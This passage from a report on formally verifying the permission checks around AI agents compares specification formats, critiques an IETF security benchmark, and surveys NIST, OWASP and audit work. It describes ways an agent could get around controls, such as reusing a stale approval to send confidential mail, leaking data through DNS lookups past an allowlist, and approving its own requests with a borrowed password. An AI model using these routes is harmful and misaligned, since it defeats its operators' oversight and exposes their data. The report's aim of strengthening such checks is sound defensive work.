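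The rule has a weakness if each system's safe success rate counts only violations of the rules that system can express. P might then look safe because nobody checked the other 40% of the rules. Sankar and colleagues' τ²-Bench results suggest that the difference can be large. With their checker and its feedback, no call that the Lean policy forbids went through, but a language model judge still flagged 6.5% of the runs, compared with 9.7% without the checker. The judge also considered rules outside the Lean policy, and it makes mistakes, so the 6.5% is only a rough estimate. A suite should score every system against the same complete set of rules.

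Besides coverage, the suite should report the share of rules on which the verifier reached an answer, because a language may be able to express a rule that its verifier cannot check in reasonable time. Coverage also counts all rules equally, so a rule about payments gets the same weight as a rule about greetings.

### Which format to use

The candidate formats describe different parts of an item:

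| Format | System | Rules about order |
|---|---|---|
| TLA+ | Yes | Yes |
| Temporal logic with past operators | No | Yes |
| SMT-LIB | One step, or a fixed number of steps | Only within those steps |
| SV-LIB | Yes, as a program | Yes, with extra variables in the program |
| Cedar | No | Only if the harness supplies the history |
| Datalog | No | Yes, over recorded events |

TLA+ suits protocols and groups of agents, but the mail item exposes a trap. TLA+ properties usually ignore steps that change no variable. The forbidden send is such a step, because M and C stay true and U stays false. A property about send steps could therefore hold even for the unguarded harness. The designer can avoid this by writing the rule about states:

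□(send_allowed ∧ M ∧ C → U)

Here send_allowed means that the harness would let an email through. With this definition, TLC stops as soon as a forbidden email becomes possible, so its counterexample for the stale-approval harness has four steps instead of five. A suite should accept either length.

Temporal logic can state the rule using only events, so the rule does not depend on how a harness stores its facts. Past operators are important for approval rules, as the deployment rule by Xavier and colleagues showed. Their privacy rule has the same gap, because it allows an agent to mail personal data before anonymizing it.

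SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, describes constraints and has no built-in notion of a run. It works well for checking an invariant. For a send step in the stale-approval harness, with primes marking the values after the step, the solver gets

(A → U) ∧ (U′ = false) ∧ (A′ = A) ∧ ¬(A′ → U′)

It finds a solution in which A and U are both true before the step, so sending a mail breaks the invariant. If the harness cleared its record, the third part would be A′ = false and no solution would exist.

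*SV-LIB 1.0* extends SMT-LIB with programs, specifications and witnesses. A designer can keep the specification in a separate file, so one harness can serve both the approval rule and the companion property. Earlier formats such as VMT and MoXI also build on SMT-LIB and describe systems as states and steps, which fits the mail item, but their support for witnesses is limited. SV-COMP's organizers value SV-LIB for its clear semantics, but version 1.0 describes the meaning of programs only informally. It also leaves concurrency to later versions, so for now it is a poor choice for items in which several agents act at once.

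Policy languages describe what a harness should permit. A Cedar policy consists of permit and forbid rules with "when" and "unless" conditions (*AutoCedar*, 2026). The mail rule would forbid sending when M and C are true, unless U is true. But Cedar keeps no memory between decisions, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) leaves rules about sequences to future work. The stale-approval fault would therefore lie in the code that supplies Cedar's facts, and an item that contained only the policy would miss it.

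Datalog, a language of facts and rules for deriving new facts, is better at tracking data. A rule can mark any text derived from confidential text as confidential too, and it can be applied repeatedly along a chain of summaries. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog partly because every evaluation ends with a unique result, which a runtime check needs. Checking such a policy before deployment is harder, and the analysis can be incomplete when rules refer to themselves.

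Sankar and colleagues' policy language has the past operators "previous", "once" and "since", so the approval rule can be written in it almost word for word. It also treats missing data as an error and denies the call, so a harness can't treat an unavailable log as evidence that the assistant has read no confidential file. *Sapien* (2026) describes permitted sequences with regular expressions that can carry data from one call to the next, and could tie an approval to the text of a mail. But it also allows plain-English conditions that a language model evaluates, and an item that used them might not have a fixed verdict.

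No single format covers everything, so a suite would probably need TLA+ for protocols and groups of agents, and a program format such as SV-LIB for harness code. The suite could state each rule as an event formula, which competing systems would translate into their own policy languages. With six languages, a common format would require 12 translators, compared with 30 for translating directly between every pair. Each translator could introduce errors, so every item should include a few traces labelled pass or fail. For the mail rule, "read mail, read file, ask, accept, send" must pass in every language, and the same trace with a second send at the end must fail.

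## Adoption by research groups, vendors and standards bodies

A verification suite is useful only if research groups run it and vendors submit systems to it. Vendors mostly respond to requests from customers and standards bodies, and in 2026 several standards bodies began to define how to evaluate the security of agents. Their published work relies on tests, audits and design principles, and none of it is known to require a machine-checked proof.

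### A draft benchmark at the IETF

The most detailed proposal is *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards. It defines 55 metrics in four groups, covering the language model, the agent's interaction with users and data, its operation over long tasks, and the underlying infrastructure, such as credentials and plugins.

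The draft has little official standing so far. Four China Mobile employees submitted the first version in July 2026 and addressed it to the IETF's Benchmarking Methodology Working Group. The file name includes an author's name, which marks the draft as an individual submission that the group has not adopted. Its intended status is "Informational", so it would not become an Internet standard even if the IETF published it. It expires on 6 January 2027 unless the authors renew it.

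Every metric is a pass rate:

metric value = test cases passed / all test cases

A late response counts as a failure. The draft describes five kinds of evaluation, none of which involves a proof: static tests of the language model, penetration tests with hostile inputs, simulation and replay of whole runs, audits of tool calls and sandboxing, and exercises in which one team attacks and another defends.

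One metric covers separate authorization for each medium-risk operation, which is very close to the mail assistant's approval rule. A tester might try 100 times to send a confidential mail without approval and find that the harness refuses every time. Even if those attempts were a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% (at 95% confidence). A bigger problem is that the harness that reuses an approval would pass if every attempt started in a new session, because there would be no old approval to reuse. A verifier would return "violated" and give the sequence of calls that the tests missed. The draft's metrics could therefore provide topics for a verification suite, with a verdict reported next to each pass rate.

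The IETF draft combines the pass rates into a score out of 100 and applies the method to two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes:

| Group of metrics | OpenClaw: score | OpenClaw: weight | Hermes: score | Hermes: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 25 | 23% | 28.57 | 23% |
| Interaction | 26.68 | 27% | 7.41 | 25% |
| Operation | 0 | 23% | 96.67 | 25% |
| Infrastructure | 9.53 | 27% | 91.67 | 27% |
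| Overall | 15.53 | | 57.3 | |

The overall scores are meant for comparing agents, but these two are not comparable because the evaluators used 16 metrics for OpenClaw and 38 for Hermes, and weighted the metric groups differently. OpenClaw's score of 25 for the language model is also puzzling, since the draft lists only two metrics in that group and both scored zero.

Evaluators may adjust the weights to suit the agent, which can change the result a great deal. Hermes scored zero on eight of its nine interaction metrics, yet the same test results would give it an overall score of 78.9 if an evaluator weighted the language model and interaction at 10% each and the other two groups at 40% each. This score is in the medium-risk range, but the medium-risk class excludes agents with a high-risk defect, and the high-risk class covers only scores below 60. An agent with a score of 78.9 and a high-risk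 defect would therefore fit neither class.

Han and colleagues warn that readers may mistake a score for proof of absolute security or apply it to other versions of the product. They recommend publishing the target, the environment and the boundaries of the evaluation along with the result. A benchmark item for verifiers needs almost the same information.

Other IETF drafts address related questions. A second proposal for the same working group measures how well agents complete network-operation tasks. *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (2026), updated in October, covers registration, discovery and access control. *Agent Principal Binding* (2026) is the most directly relevant to formal evidence. It separates the status of a specification, the status of its implementation and the type of evidence behind a security claim. These labels would let readers distinguish a counterexample in a formal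 model of MCP from a failed test of the MCP library.

### NIST's work on agents

In January 2026, NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which invited comments on how to measure and improve the security of agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies, among them a request from Google for shared infrastructure that includes agent-specific benchmarks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that industry groups also recommended reference implementations and research on agent verification. "Verification" can mean any kind of checking in such letters, so their recommendation is weak evidence of demand for proofs. The demand for better security evidence is clearer, since *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin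 and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that security concerns are a barrier to adopting agents.

In February 2026, NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which supports industry standards, open protocols and research. The research includes security evaluations that should inform both protocol designers and consumers who compare products. A verification suite could help designers almost immediately, because a counterexample shows which step of a protocol to change, but consumers would need results on actual products.

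NIST's design tenets of October 2026 come closest to the approach that formal verification needs. Booth (2026) published the ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* with two NIST colleagues and a co-author from the research organization MITRE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for records that an agent cannot alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for deterministic access decisions.

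This separation makes it possible to prove properties of the harness without trusting the language model. A deterministic decision gives the same answer for the same facts, so a verifier can examine it like any other function. Determinism alone is not enough, however, because a deterministic harness can make the same mistake every time, as the mail harness that reuses approvals does. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide, and says that current technology does not yet fully meet every tenet. If the demonstrations included a specification for each tenet and a faulty system that violates it, other groups could use them as benchmark items.

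Since an executive order of September 2026, US agencies have written "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now called CAISSI, and its recent documents use the term "SI agents".

### OWASP, MLCommons and the foundation behind MCP

OWASP, a non-profit organization for software security, publishes a Top 10 list of risks for agentic applications. In the IETF draft, the list determines which attacks the defence exercises must cover. It would help a suite designer in the same way, but someone has to turn a risk category such as "the agent misuses a tool" into a specification such as "each outside mail needs its own approval" before a verifier can check it.

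MLCommons is an industry consortium best known for MLPerf, which benchmarks the speed of AI hardware and software. Its AILuminate benchmark grades language models' replies to hazardous prompts. These grades are weak evidence of a harness's security, because the harness's permission check has to work even when the language model fails. MLCommons is still relevant because it has experience running shared tests for competing companies.

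The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts MCP. The Future of Life Institute reports in its *NIST RFI Response* taking part in the foundation's working groups on agent governance. The foundation would be well placed to maintain a formal model of MCP alongside the protocol's English documents. When Zheng and colleagues found a clause with two readings, they had to let the model checker explore both. The protocol's maintainers could decide which reading is right and revise the text to remove the ambiguity.

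### What vendors publish

Little safety information about commercial agents is public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 agents, of which only four had safety documents about the agent itself. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and 23 had no data from third-party testing.

These numbers measure disclosure, and a company may test its agent carefully without publishing anything. A buyer cannot tell such a company from one that does not test carefully. Safety documents for the underlying language model do not resolve this, since they do not describe the harness. The index also covers only one point in time, and some vendors may have published more since.

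A few products already contain tools from formal methods. Amazon's agent platform, AgentCore, uses the policy language Cedar to decide which tool calls may pass through its gateway. Amazon says this control does not depend on the language model's judgement, which follows from the design if every call goes through the gateway. Most of the published evidence concerns Cedar's rule evaluator, for which its developers have machine-checked proofs and extensive tests. It does not show that a customer's policy expresses what the customer meant, or that the facts supplied to the evaluator are current.

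A vendor could show how its platform keeps such facts current by submitting a complete configuration to a shared benchmark suite. For the mail assistant, the configuration would include the policy, the code that maintains the approvals, and a list of every route to the send tool. The verdict would then cover the whole configuration that customers use, not only its best-tested part.

### Why a vendor might stay away

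Many companies regard their harness code as a trade secret. They could instead publish an abstract formal model, as SV-COMP's hardware counterparts and protocol researchers do for designs, but outsiders could not tell whether the product matches it. An evaluator could provide stronger evidence by rerunning the verifier on the real code inside the company's systems and publishing only the verdict, the specification, the assumptions and a cryptographic fingerprint of the version examined. Customers could then compare the fingerprint with that of the software they received.

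In March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks must stay secret. The agreement does not specifically concern proofs about harnesses. Witnesses would make confidential evaluations easier to trust, because a small independent program could check them on the company's machines. To check an invariant for the mail harness, the program would still need access to the code or formal model that the invariant describes. The invariant may also reveal something about the design, so a company might want to keep it private too.

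Frequent updates are more likely to invalidate test results than proofs that assume the language model may choose any action. Such a proof still holds when the language model is replaced, but it may become invalid when the vendor changes the permission check, adds a tool or connects a new service. Vendors could limit the work of repeating the verification by keeping the permission layer small and separate, and by running the verifier automatically whenever that layer changes. The result should always include the version examined.

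Some measurements will have to be repeated. Based on Vassilev's argument about guardrails, NIST recommends continually searching for new attacks, making regular updates and preparing to recover quickly. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) name three core problems in evaluating agents for security work: staleness, weaknesses in the benchmarks and uncertainty about what happens at runtime.

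The time needed to write specifications may be the hardest obstacle for smaller companies. If a careful formula, its labelled traces and an independent review took one working day per rule, the 42 enforceable rules of the τ²-Bench airline policy would take about two months. The one-day figure is only illustrative, since nobody has published a reliable average, but work on that scale would make a company hesitate to start from nothing.

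A shared suite could reduce that work with templates. The approval rule needs the same logical form at many companies, and each company would fill in which tools send data outside and which files are confidential. Each company would still have to settle questions such as whether an approval lasts overnight. Templates also spread mistakes. If the published rule allowed an approval to be reused, every company that copied the rule would have the same gap. The template should therefore be published with the labelled traces, so that a company can see what the rule permits before adopting it.

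A vendor could also tune a configuration to handle only the published items in a small suite. One answer is to keep some items unpublished and have an independent body run them. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* programme, which started in July 2026, is a possible example. Developers submit AI models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment on unseen data, which reduces the risk of contamination from training data (NIST, 2026). Its first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet test agents or verifiers.

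Someone with no product in the competition needs to keep the hidden items secret and maintain the public ones, which includes correcting wrong labels, updating simulated services and settling disputes about unclear rules. Academics could organize the contest, since medals and publications already attract teams to software verification, but research grants end and people change jobs. A consortium such as MLCommons could collect fees to fund steady maintenance, but paying vendors might gain too much influence over the items. A government agency would be more independent of vendors, but its priorities might change after an election.

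Dividing the work among several groups seems more realistic than giving a benchmark a single owner. Protocol maintainers could confirm how their documents should be read, researchers could write items and run the verifiers, and an independent evaluator could hold the hidden cases. All three would need funding for work that produces few new papers. Labels in older Android suites have gone uncorrected, which suggests that goodwill alone does not keep a benchmark accurate for long.

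### Whether to standardize now

Supporters of early standardization can point to the growing number of case studies that nobody can compare. Delay could also allow a different format to become established first. If customers come to expect a weighted pass rate like the one in the IETF draft, vendors will organize their evidence around test cases, and their reports will have no obvious place for a proof.

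Standards can also affect what buyers ask for before any law requires them. The law firm Pillsbury suggests that NIST's agent initiative may lead to guidance that influences procurement requirements and companies' checks on their vendors. A company buying a mail assistant could then ask several vendors for a verification result on the same approval rule, which is difficult while each vendor writes its own rule.

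Others prefer to wait because the basic concepts are still changing. In February 2026, NIST was still asking organizations, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how AI agents differ from other software agents and which standards exist for their access rights. The draft guidance announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded agent evaluations from its best-practice document, citing extra difficulties such as harness design and sandbox configuration.

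The definitions of attacks are also unfinished. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft that NIST published on 9 November, offers a taxonomy of attacks and defences to give later standards a common language. A benchmark suite that fixes its list of attackers before the taxonomy is final might have to change it within a year. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, asked NIST to take an iterative approach with real-world testing.

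These arguments are stronger for some parts of a suite than for others. Waiting makes sense for pass marks and overall scores of running agents, which depend heavily on the language model, the simulated user and the choice of tasks. A pass mark of 60% safe completion could be demanding this year and trivial next year. The format of an item is much more stable, and SV-COMP has used a similar one since 2012.

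In August, NIST (2026) introduced TEVV-Athlon, an AI testing and evaluation framework that organizations can customize for applications including agents. Customization makes a framework easier to adopt, but two organizations that customize it differently may get results that cannot be compared, as happened with OpenClaw and Hermes. A reasonable compromise would be to fix a small set of items and their format now, with version numbers, and set pass marks only after several groups have published results.

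### Audits and what a verdict could prove

Vendors may take more interest in formal evidence once outside auditors start asking for it. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Illinois deals with audit duties in law, through SB 315.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The recommended measures include independent external auditors, least-privilege access and network allowlists that send traffic through a monitored gateway, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.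 ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a task group on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment gave feedback on the document.

Some of these measures translate easily into specifications. For the network, the rule could be

□(connect(d) → d ∈ allowlist ∧ through_gateway(d))

where d is the destination of a connection. The difficulty lies in the word "connection". Computers look up the address of a website before contacting it, and an agent can hide data in the name it looks up. A formal model that left out these lookups could return "holds" while data escaped through them. An auditor would need to see the list of modelled routes as well as the verdict.

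The agencies define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or controls. Actions directed by an attacker do not count as uninstructed. A leak of the price list by the mail assistant would therefore meet the definition unless the assistant was following instructions in a stranger's message. The approval rule covers both cases because the formal model allows the language model to make any call for any reason. One proof could thus support audits of both security against outsiders and control over the agent itself.

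A benchmark score would not be enough for either audit, because it only measures how often a verifier gave the right answer on the suite's systems. The auditor also needs the verifier's verdict on the company's own harness, with a witness that a separate program has checked. Records must show that the company deployed the version examined, with the same settings.

Even this covers only part of an ordinary audit, in which the auditor usually checks whether a control is well designed and whether it worked throughout a given period. The proof addresses the design, but the auditor needs logs, access records and interviews to establish that nobody opened another route to the mail server in March, or gave the assistant an employee's password so that it could approve its own requests. The auditor could also ask the company to run the verifier on a copy of the harness with a deliberate fault, which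 is a quick check on the specification.

Neither a vendor's voluntary promise to use an external auditor nor a general duty to be audited settles how much weight verification results should carry. Auditors will probably have to decide case by case until a recognized standard specifies which properties, assumptions and witnesses to expect. A vendor that submits a verdict of "violated" may also have to hand over the counterexample, which could later be used to show that the vendor knew about the fault. Giving vendors time to repair faults confidentially, as researchers commonly do for software vulnerabilities, would make participation less risky, provided that the verdict becomes public afterwards.
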